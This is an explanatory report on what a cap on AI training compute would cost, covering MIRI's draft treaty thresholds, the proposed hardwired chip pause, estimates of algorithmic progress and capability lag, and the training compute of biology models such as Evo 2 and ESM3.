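# What would be lost by capping AI training below the current frontier: medicine, biodefense and the economy

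## What a cap below the frontier would forbid and what it would leave in use

A training-compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation anyone may use to train a single AI model. Several groups of researchers have proposed limits on training frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given date, as the core of an international agreement. They mainly fear that developers will otherwise build AI systems that nobody can control. Some of the proposed limits are below the computation used to train the largest models of 2025, so a state that signed would have to stop its companies from training models of a size they already know how to train. Supporters expect such a cap to make catastrophe less likely. It would also mean losing some scientific work, company revenue and medicines that better models might have helped to find. The size of these losses depends first on what the cap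 forbids.

### Training, inference and the counting of FLOP

The models behind today's chatbots consist of numbers called weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. Training is the search for good values for these weights. In pre-training, a program goes through an enormous body of text, predicts each next fragment and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. In post-training, developers adjust the model further, for instance so that it follows instructions or works through a problem in steps. Both stages consist of arithmetic on specialized chips. One arithmetic step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

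Training is largely a one-off expense, while running the finished model, called inference, costs money every time a customer asks a question. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes compute (chips, data centers and electricity) as a frontier laboratory's main input, which must be divided among paying customers, safety research and the next model. Chips barred from frontier training could therefore be used to serve customers, which would offset part of the loss from a cap.

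The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, would rather limit models' capabilities directly than cap the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train them. But as MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains, nobody knows a model's capabilities until after training, when it may be too late to contain them. A developer can estimate FLOP before a run begins, and inspectors who can see the chips can check the figure. Training compute also roughly tracks capability, although a model trained with better data and methods can beat one that used more FLOP, and there are still technical disputes about how to count FLOP.

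A cap could be a freeze or a rollback, and the losses from each would be very different. A freeze stops new training above the limit but lets people go on using existing models. A rollback also withdraws the existing models trained above the limit. Businesses and laboratories would lose tools on the first day of a rollback, while the loss from a freeze would start near zero and grow with each year in which a better model would otherwise have appeared. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, describes a freeze when she points out that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and people could still use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as they do today. She adds that nobody has come close to making the most of those models. That is a fair reason to expect a freeze to do little harm early on, but it is weak evidence about the tenth year.

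### The MIRI draft

In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty whose main provision was a global compute cap, a ban on developing AI systems above an agreed amount of computation. In November 2025 MIRI published a far more detailed version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which has fifteen articles with commentary. It defines superintelligence as AI with cognitive performance so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each would hold a veto on its Executive Council. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work.

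Article IV contains the training rules, and there are three numbers in it.

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal. The draft calls this the Strict Threshold.
- Above 10^23 FLOP, post-training is illegal. Any further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training, so this is the limit that governs updates to existing models.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer may train a new model only with prior approval and under monitoring.

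Anyone may train without permission below 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, Nvidia data-center chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. By the same arithmetic, a thousand H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about twelve days. MIRI puts the cost of a run that size at around a million dollars, which is a small sum in this industry.

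Training runs in the middle band need approval as well as monitoring. A developer must hand over all the training code, give the technical body supervised access to the data and estimate the total FLOP beforehand. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be physically present and approve the run in writing, and either side may refuse. The run may use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body can halt it partway through if it sees worrying behavior. A drug company that wanted to use 5 × 10^22 FLOP to train a new model would therefore need written approval from two rival governments.

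The table shows how far below the frontier the limit lies. Its figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are rough estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, rather than numbers released by the developers. The other figures come from MIRI's two documents.

| Limit or model | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring begins | 10^22 | one hundredth |
| Ban on post-training | 10^23 | one tenth |
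| Ban on training | 10^24 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | 3 times |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 4 × 10^24 | 4 times |
| gpt-oss-120B | about 5 × 10^24 | 5 times |
| GPT-4 | about 2 × 10^25 | 20 times |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 | 500 times |

Scher and colleagues describe the limit as slightly below models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, while MIRI elsewhere calls it far lower than the frontier. Both can be true, as the table shows, because DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, came close to the best American models with a small fraction of their compute. The limit is therefore slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 but far below that used for xAI's Grok 4. Between 50 and 100 models had crossed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. About 30 had crossed 10^25, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, and GPT-4 was the first to do so.

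People could keep using every one of those models, partly because developers have published the weights of many of them and no treaty can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. A treaty can still stop large modifications, which is the purpose of the tighter limit on post-training. By the definitions above, the MIRI draft is a freeze. Scher and colleagues do not ask anyone to scrap a model, though they cite rollbacks as precedent for setting a limit below what already exists. One of these is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the great powers scrap dozens of warships.

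The freeze would still have some effect on the use of old models. Within 120 days, every cluster larger than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Owners could keep their chips and continue running old models there, but a facility would have to close if its operators could not show that its chips were doing no forbidden training. Another article restricts research into more efficient AI chips and the processes for making them. The price of inference depends a good deal on the quality of the chips, so it would probably fall more slowly than without the agreement. That would be a loss to users of existing models that does not show up in a comparison of training thresholds.

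The same article restricts research into training methods that would greatly raise the capability of general-purpose models or cut the compute they need. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given capability fall about threefold each year, so without the research restriction, developers could train increasingly capable models while staying under a fixed cap. How fast a capped world could catch up with the current frontier depends heavily on whether this restriction holds. The article also restricts research into distributed training, because methods that need little communication between machines let a developer spread one run over many sites, each of which looks like ordinary computing (*Beyond Training*, 2026).

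Article IV lets the technical body authorize exemptions for named uses, and it lists safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An exemption could permit a run above 10^24 FLOP under oversight, or create a presumption of approval for a run in the monitored band. The research article also leaves narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and scientific discovery open. Neither article grants an exemption itself. The head of the technical body would have to judge the activity safe, and Washington or Beijing could veto the decision, so the value of the medical exemption depends on rules that have not been written.

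### Why MIRI chose a low limit

MIRI's first consideration in choosing its low limit is that the world should have the most advanced AI it can have without substantially increasing catastrophic risk. It concedes that a limit set too low "would leave a huge amount of value on the table," but does not estimate how much.

MIRI proposes a low cap chiefly because nobody knows how much compute would produce a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. Scaling laws are measured regularities that relate training compute to a model's error in predicting text. MIRI argues that they can't be used to forecast the danger point, because there is no known way to infer dangerous abilities from prediction error. The laws also assume fixed methods and data, and both are improving quickly. MIRI judges that current models may already be near some of the abilities it fears. AI companies had begun to say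 that they could not rule out substantial help to novices in developing biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI had announced that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right thing to do is brake hard.

The other reason for a low cap is delay, since MIRI imagined that an agreement would take effect one to two years after it wrote. If training efficiency tripled each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then match one of 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the old efficiency, which is about the range of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. MIRI thinks the recent trend is faster still. It gave little weight to one argument for a higher cap, that a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to spot than one of 10^24 on a thousand.

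The case is coherent if one accepts MIRI's view of the danger, and it does not need certainty. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the halt. The fog comparison, however, assumes that braking does the driver almost no harm. If limiting AI training means that some patients wait years longer for a treatment, the right limit depends on how many patients wait and for how long, as well as on how close the danger is. MIRI says that it is not tied to the numbers in its proposal and expects negotiators to revise them. The agreement's duration is also open. It could last for decades, with a review conference every three years, and under a freeze the duration would probably affect the total loss more than a tenfold change in the threshold.

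### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper proposing a different design. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it to Nautilus. The "hardwired pause" would stop frontier training for perhaps ten years. Factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and would instead make inference-only chips, which run finished models efficiently but are of no practical use for training.

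Enforcement would depend on the chip supply chain, in which one Dutch company, ASML, builds all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Existing training chips would remain for a while, subject to verification. Fithian thinks large-scale cheating would be hard to hide, because training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months. He concedes that verification tools are still in development.

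Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, the Spanish version of a Project Syndicate op-ed, suggest that the pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. They want states to keep collecting the economic benefits of inference throughout. Some of the replacement chips might have the weights of one approved model built into the circuitry. Such chips already exist, but few buyers want hardware tied to a model that will be out of date within months, and a pause would remove that objection. In the English text, which Mint carried, they add that the old training chips would be phased out once production of the new ones had ramped up, and that governments could set up internationally run "scientific preserves" where researchers use training-capable chips for declared work.

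The hardwired pause is also a freeze, but it would set its limit at the frontier as it stands when the pause begins. MIRI would cap new models at a size developers passed years ago and let existing larger models keep running. The best model available when a hardwired pause begins would be a late-2026 model or better, and both proposals would preserve it. Under MIRI's rules, a university could still train a small model on any chips it likes. Under a hardwired pause, once the old training chips are gone, even modest training could depend on access to a preserve or on leftover hardware, unless the rules exempted small machines. Holliday says the new chips could be set up to run only approved models, meaning those that have passed safety standards. A widely used model that failed them would in effect disappear along with the old chips, which would be a rollback for its users.

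### Policy in December 2026

No international cap on training compute is in force, and the governments of the United States and China have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, as Nautilus reports. Existing limits are voluntary. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, and a few hours later OpenAI's leaders called for adjustable limits on how far a superintelligence may surpass humans, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost that quotes Amodei's announcement.

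Amodei also wants Congress to legislate. He sees two ways to slow the most powerful models, and he would rather ban training and deploying models beyond a certain capability without adequate safeguards than limit the compute that companies devote to capabilities. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* suggests that US regulation is heading toward a milder measure than either, longer safety testing before public release. That would delay the release of finished models by some months while the laboratories went on training larger ones.

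## How far capability would fall behind under a cap

To price a cap, someone has to compare two futures, of which only one will happen. Call the benefits of AI in year t without a cap U(t), and the benefits in the same year with a cap C(t). They can be lives, dollars or discoveries, so long as both use the same unit. The forgone value of a cap that lasts T years is the yearly gap, added up:

Forgone value = [U(1) − C(1)] + [U(2) − C(2)] + ... + [U(T) − C(T)]

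Nobody can observe both the capped and uncapped worlds, so a practical way to estimate the loss is to use the lag, the number of years by which capability in the capped world trails the uncapped one. If the lag in year t is L years, people in the capped world have roughly the capability that the uncapped world had L years earlier. That year's loss is then about U(t) − U(t − L), where U(t) is the benefit from AI in year t without a cap. This approximation assumes that benefits depend only on the best model available. In reality, firms keep finding uses for old models, and hospitals may take years to adopt new ones. But the approximation still shows how the loss builds up.

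Under a freeze, the first bracket is close to zero and the later ones grow. A rollback to 10^24 FLOP would make even the first one large, because people would immediately lose GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4. They would have to rely on models like OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about a ninth of the training compute of gpt-oss-120b (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*) and so falls just under the cap.

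### Catching up with a frontier that stands still

Suppose the limit is 10^24 FLOP and the best existing model took 5 × 10^26 to train, as Grok 4 did. To match it, a capped developer has to make up a factor of 500 through better methods and data. Luisa Rodriguez, on the podcast of the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, compares a compute ceiling to a limit on a car's fuel, where engineers build a more efficient engine and the car goes faster on the same tank.

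If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, the wait for a 500-fold reduction is log(500)/log(r) years. With r = 3, the reduction is 243-fold after five years and reaches 500-fold after about 5.7 years. The table repeats this calculation for other caps and for four published rates of algorithmic progress.

| Cap (FLOP) | Gap to a frontier of 5 × 10^26 | Years at 3× a year | Years at 6× | Years at 16× | Years at 60× |
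|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 500-fold | 5.7 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 10^25 | 50-fold | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 10^26 | 5-fold | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

At the slowest rate, raising the cap a hundredfold, from 10^24 to 10^26, shortens the wait from 5.7 years to 1.5. Assuming the fastest rate instead, with the cap still at 10^24, shortens it by the same amount. So uncertainty about the rate matters about as much as anything negotiators are likely to argue over.

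### Why the published rates run from 3 to 60

The threefold rate, the oldest estimate, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the pre-training compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The data end before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and they exclude post-training. Newer work doesn't rule out the threefold rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5× a year from data that include post-training, with an interval from roughly 2× to 37×.

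The sixfold rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which used 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale. The paper then compared models in the same family, which share a training recipe but differ in size, to estimate how much capability extra compute adds by itself. It attributed the rest of the improvement to better methods and data. Only three families had enough data, all generations of Meta's Llama with four models each. One of the three implies a rate of 4× and another 20×, and the full uncertainty range is 1× to 50×.

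The two fastest rates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the MIRI draft. Scher took a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and measured how fast the least compute used to reach each score fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate across scores is 16× a year. A weighted mean, with weights he chose by judgment, is 57×, which he rounds to 60×. His own best guess is 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

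Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who worked on the sixfold estimate, objected in the comments that a couple of models that used a lot of compute, such as Grok 3, drove the result. Scher reran the numbers without them, the median stayed at 16×, and Shah withdrew that objection. He still thinks the method overstates progress, because developers tune later models to the benchmarks and reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to answering. But he agreed that 3× is too low for this kind of progress, and he forecast about 13× for the following year.

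Scher measures catch-up, the speed at which followers reproduce a capability that somebody already has. Followers have the advantage of knowing that the capability is possible, and they can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. Progress at the frontier is slower. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) found both speeds in the same dataset of 809 models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold in about two years. Progress shared across the whole field amounted to only 7.5-fold over a similar period, and training compute explained 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier.

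Under a cap, progress would probably be fast until developers caught up with the old frontier, and slower after that. Under a freeze the old frontier models would still be running, so developers could learn from them by distillation, if the rules allowed it, and close the gap quickly. Past the old frontier they would have no better models to copy. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post by Anson Ho, notes that distillation lowers the compute needed to reach a known capability but doesn't open up a higher one. In ChinaTalk, the think tank IFP calculates that American laboratories' 16-fold advantage in compute should put them about 13 months ahead of Chinese ones, and that distillation recovers about half of that lead. The arithmetic that follows assumes progress of 6× to 16× a year up to the old frontier and 3× to 6× beyond it. This split is a judgment, and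 Ho's own best guess for overall progress is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

The 500-fold gap used in the calculation is also uncertain. Shah describes the Grok models as cases where developers are widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so the true gap to the best models of 2025 was probably smaller. But the frontier has moved since then, and each further fivefold increase in its compute adds 1.5 years to the wait at the slowest rate and 0.4 years at the fastest.

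### When the frontier keeps moving

The loss from a cap depends on how far the frontier would have advanced without it. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), while *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth over the last decade at fourfold a year. Capped developers would still benefit from better methods, but not from this growth in compute.

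Researchers combine the two in a quantity called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Let G be the gap at the start, g the yearly growth in frontier compute and r the yearly gain from methods. The uncapped world's effective compute grows by g × r each year and the capped world's by r, so the ratio between them widens by a factor of g every year, however fast methods improve. To turn the ratio into years, find the date at which the uncapped world had the effective compute that the capped world has in year t. The difference between the two dates is the lag:

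Lag in year t = [ln G + t × ln g] ÷ [ln g + ln r]

Under a freeze, the formula applies only after capped developers pass the old frontier. Until then, the best model available is still the one from the day the cap began, so the lag is the number of years since that day. The next table assumes a cap of 10^24, a starting gap of 500 and fivefold growth in the uncapped world.

| Yearly gain from methods | Lag after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Lag added each year after catch-up |
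|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60× | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| 16× | 1.0 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 0.4 |
| 6× | 1.0 | 4.2 | 6.6 | 0.5 |
| 3× | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.2 | 0.6 |
| None in the capped world | 1.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | never catches up |

Even at 60× a year, a capped world that overtakes the old frontier after 18 months is still almost four years behind after ten years. As a rough check, the formula gives a lag of about 12 months for a 16-fold gap in compute with r = 3, close to IFP's 13. A rollback would begin 1.1 to 2.3 years behind, depending on the rate, and would follow the same formula from the first day. Once new models under the cap overtake the old frontier, a freeze and a rollback have the same lag, and they differ only in what people went without before then.

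Frontier compute may not keep growing fivefold a year. Whitfill and colleagues use OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. If compute grew only twofold a year and methods improved sixfold, capability under a cap would fall behind by about 0.3 years each year instead of 0.5.

The bottom row is the one that fits MIRI's plan. Scher and colleagues also restrict research into better algorithms, so r is supposed to be small in their design. If the restriction worked completely, the capped world would fall a year further behind every year, and no new model would reach even the old frontier. *The Closing Window* (2026) points to another way to get the same result, by lowering the threshold as training becomes more efficient. In both cases, the treaty is meant to prevent the catch-up shown in the first table.

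*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues more optimistically that models from developers with little compute catch up in the long run unless shared progress across the field drops to zero. But it assumes that these developers benefit from better hardware as well as better methods. A fixed limit on FLOP removes the hardware benefit, since a faster chip only reaches the limit sooner.

### Whether a cap would slow the methods too

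*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how many of the 36 pre-training innovations behind two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, could have been developed under a compute cap. Barnett, who works at MIRI, used the original paper for each innovation to estimate the FLOP its experiments used and the capacity of the hardware. About half would have fit within a limit on total experimental compute equal to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. About half would also have fit within a limit of eight H100 chips, which is half of what the MIRI draft would let anyone keep outside an inspected facility. Nine of the 36 needed almost no FLOP because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

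Barnett's limits apply to a whole research effort, which is stricter than the draft's limit on a single run. He concludes that compute caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically, which supports the upper rows of the lag table.

The study undercounts the compute used to develop innovations, because published papers leave out failed experiments and the later work of proving a method at scale, and closed laboratories publish little. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount used was also rising about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median one will need 10^24 FLOP and about a thousand H100s by 2028, and limits at that level might begin to slow innovation.

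A larger problem is that Barnett counts innovations without considering how much each was worth. Josephson and his colleagues (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, sorted advances into those that help at any scale and those that help only with a lot of compute. They tested three of the first kind together on a small language model and got a gain equivalent to 3.5 times more compute. Advances of the second kind can be equivalent to 10 to 50 times more compute, or beyond, and Josephson guesses that they account for perhaps 99% of the historical total. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, shows how both findings can hold. Its inventors needed one machine with eight chips and about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, far below any proposed limit, but most of its advantage appeared only when others scaled it up.

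*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reaches the same conclusion by experiment and warns that regulatory limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress. According to Epoch AI, the transformer's advantage over an older design in these tests grew from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. The runs were all small, at most 10^18 FLOP. A developer limited to 10^24 FLOP already has the benefits of scale up to that point and would lose only those that need more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, compute sets a ceiling on capability, no matter how clever the researchers are.

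The evidence is mixed on whether a fixed pre-training budget puts a ceiling on capability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 model checkpoints released between 2022 and 2026 to estimate the best score attainable with a given budget. On four of six benchmarks, curves fitted to earlier models still described later ones, so the best score for a given budget had stayed about the same. In mathematical reasoning it kept rising. Epoch AI reports that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks the more likely explanation is better data, which would also help a developer under a cap.

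Ho and colleagues give a middle estimate. On their scale, frontier capability has risen about 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better methods with constant compute would have raised it about 0.3 units a year, with an uncertainty range of 0.1 to 0.5. At 0.3 units a year, a capped world would take nearly two years to make the progress an uncapped world makes in one.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate the delay from the length of tasks that AI agents can finish. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human needs. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the horizon grows in proportion to compute, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. If compute growth slows as OpenAI projects, agents that can do month-long tasks at 50% reliability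 would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. The delays are more useful than the dates, because the dates rest on an older trend in which the horizon doubled every seven months, and Ho and colleagues note signs that the doubling time had fallen to about four months in 2024.

That forecast is for a slowdown, and a cap is harsher. The model treats compute for training and compute for experiments separately, and a limit on the size of training runs would stop only the first from growing. The paper borrows a figure for OpenAI in which growth in experiment compute matters about 95% as much as growth in training compute. With that figure, the horizon would grow about half as fast as before and fall half a year further behind for every year of the cap, in line with the sixfold row of the lag table. A hardwired pause, which phases out training chips,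 would eventually stop both kinds of growth, and progress would fade. The model assumes that AI never automates AI research well enough to get around a shortage of compute. If it did, the uncapped world would pull away much faster, so more would be lost under a cap, but the cap would also prevent more of what its supporters fear.

### What existing models could still provide

The lag counts only new models, and people would keep getting more out of old ones. Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, lists what could continue during a pause. Engineers could improve the software that lets a model use tools and check its work, adjust the model's weights for particular jobs, and run data centers more efficiently. Companies could reorganize their work around existing models. Guthmann asks how much growth would still be lost, and says he hasn't seen a great analysis of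 the question.

By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, individual post-training improvements have usually raised capability as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. But Guthmann imagines teams using a hundredth of a model's original training compute for post-training each year, and the MIRI draft allows less. Its post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP is about 0.5% of the compute used to train GPT-4 and 0.02% of that used to train Grok 4.

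Letting a reasoning model think for longer, which uses more inference, can also improve its answers. Ruiloba Portilla found that to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP used some 111,000 tokens (fragments of text), while models trained with a tenth of that compute used 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. He estimates that offsetting a tenfold cut in training compute usually takes around 25 times more inference. At either rate, closing a 500-fold gap would take more than a thousand times the inference. Probably no amount of inference would be enough, because in every period he examined, scores stopped rising past a certain number of tokens. That number has grown as models have improved, but a strict cap would slow such improvement.

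Rodriguez thinks wider adoption of today's models alone could still transform science, medicine and the economy. Without a cap, people would be slow to adopt the better models too, so for a while the benefits either way would depend more on how people work than on which model they have. Nobody has measured how much value today's models could still add, and the claim is weaker for work they can't do at all.

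The gains from reorganizing work around a capped model and building better tools for it would run out. A company can rebuild its work around a given model only once, and better tools eventually reach the limits of what the model can do. Most of these improvements would also happen without a cap, so they reduce the loss from a cap only where it brings them about sooner. A cap might do that, because a firm has more reason to spend two years building around a model if it knows the model will still be the best available in five years than if it expects a replacement within months.

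## Which biology and medicine models a cap would catch

The lag worked out above applies to general-purpose models. Most of the AI that biologists use is specialized and far smaller. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models, and where developers report training compute, it ranges from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. The largest biology runs used about a hundredth as much compute as a frontier run.

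A cap affects a particular tool if the training compute of the tool, or of any larger model it was built on, exceeds the limit. The underlying model matters because about one in five models in the database is an existing model adjusted for a new task. A cap could also block a bigger successor to the tool, but that is a loss only if the successor would have worked better.

Developers often leave out the FLOP figure. For models that work like language models, the standard approximation is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens used in training. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) applies it to small protein models. Evo 2, a DNA model, has 40.3 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, which gives 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as its developers' own estimate.

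The approximation also helps catch mistakes. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) gives a figure of 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version of ESM3, a protein model, which has 1.4 billion weights. Even if that version saw all 771 billion tokens, it would have needed only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) gives the same figure for the 98-billion-weight version, which is much more plausible. Depending on how the MIRI draft is read, a run of that size would be either illegal or open to anyone without permission.

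### What the models do and how large they are

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does and which drugs will bind to it. AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the chain. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 predict how proteins fit together with other molecules, and Boltz-2, from MIT, also estimates how tightly a drug candidate will bind.

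Protein language models such as ESM3 and ESMC learn much as a chatbot does in pre-training, except that they fill in missing amino acids instead of words. Evolution tends to preserve proteins that work, so a model that predicts natural sequences well learns a lot about which changes a protein can tolerate. Evo 2 does the same for DNA. If the model gives a sequence a much lower probability after one letter is changed, the mutation is probably harmful. In tests on BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, Evo 2 distinguished harmless variants from potentially harmful ones with over 90% accuracy (Arc Institute, *AI can now model and design the genetic code*). Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome learns directly from laboratory measurements of what stretches of DNA do in cells, according to *RAGenome* (2026).

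The table places each model against limits of 10^22, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4 is there for comparison.

| Model | Year | Use | Training compute (FLOP) | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGenome | 2025 | Effects of DNA changes on gene activity | No figure; assumed under 10^22 | Below 10^22 |
| Boltz-2 | 2025 | Shapes of complexes, strength of drug binding | Up to 1.2 × 10^22 (estimate) | Around 10^22 |
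| AlphaFold 2 | 2021 | Shape of a protein | Up to 1.5 × 10^22 (estimate) | Around 10^22 |
| Evo 1 | 2024 | Bacterial and viral DNA | 1.3 × 10^22 | 10^22 to 10^23 |
| AlphaFold 3 | 2024 | Shapes of proteins with other molecules | Up to 4 × 10^22 (estimate) | 10^22 to 10^23 |
| Chai-1 | 2024 | Shapes of proteins with other molecules | No figure; assumed similar to AlphaFold 3 | 10^22 to 10^23 |
| Evo 2, 7B version | 2025 | DNA from all forms of life | 9 × 10^22 (calculated) | 10^22 to 10^23 |
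| ESMC 6B, the base of ESMFold2 | 2026 | Protein language model; shapes and design | 2.4 × 10^23 | 10^23 to 10^24 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 2023 | Protein language model | 6 × 10^23 | 10^23 to 10^24 |
| ESM3, 98B version | 2024 | Protein sequence, shape and function | 1.07 × 10^24 | 10^24 to 10^25 |
| Evo 2, 40B version | 2025 | DNA from all forms of life | 2.25 × 10^24 | 10^24 to 10^25 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | General-purpose | About 2 × 10^25 | Above 10^25 |

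The figures for Evo, ESM3 and xTrimo come from Brixi and colleagues, and the one for ESMC comes from *ESMC 6B hf*, the model description by its developer, Biohub. Compute for the structure predictors is harder to estimate. Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* puts Evo 2 at about 150 times AlphaFold's compute, which implies 1.5 × 10^22 for AlphaFold. The blogger seongokryu reports that AlphaFold 2 used 128 of Google's TPUv3 chips for about eleven days, which would give the same total if the chips ran at full speed. Training runs don't reach full speed, so the true number is probably lower. The entries for AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 convert his figures of roughly 1,400 and 450 GPU-days in the same way, assuming the chips were Nvidia A100s.

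None of the biology models reaches 10^25 FLOP. A cap of 10^24 would catch the largest versions of ESM3 and Evo 2, and a cap of 10^23 would also catch xTrimo and ESMC 6B. A cap of 10^22, the level at which the MIRI draft starts to require permission, would catch most of the rest. Most of the models in Epoch AI's database come from universities, so academic groups would bear most of this paperwork.

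A freeze would still allow people to use Evo 2 and ESM3. Under a rollback, ESM3's developer could withdraw the 98-billion-weight version, which it never released, but no one could recall Evo 2, which anyone can download. The hardwired pause would catch far more of the models in the table because it limits the supply of training chips rather than the size of a training run.

### Whether bigger biology models are better

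Compute for biology models is still growing, but more slowly than it did before about 2021. Epoch AI fitted trends to the four largest models at each date and found recent growth of about 3.7-fold a year for protein language models and 2.2-fold for specialized models such as AlphaFold. The rate for specialized models is very uncertain, with an interval of 1.1 to 7.4. If it holds, a successor to AlphaFold 3 would cross 10^24 FLOP in 2028 or 2029. The largest public sequence models have already crossed that threshold. Their training compute roughly doubled each year, from 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2023 to 1.07 × 10^24 in 2024 and 2.25 × 10^24 in 2025, and at that pace one would reach 10^25 in about 2027.

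Developers say the extra compute improves their models. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* reports that the information about protein structure in its models improves predictably with training compute. *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) finds that these models still look undertrained well past the point where a text model of the same size would have had enough training, and concludes that larger ones would be substantially better. Much of this evidence concerns how well a model predicts hidden amino acids or recovers structure, whereas drug developers care about particular tasks, such as predicting which mutations break a protein.

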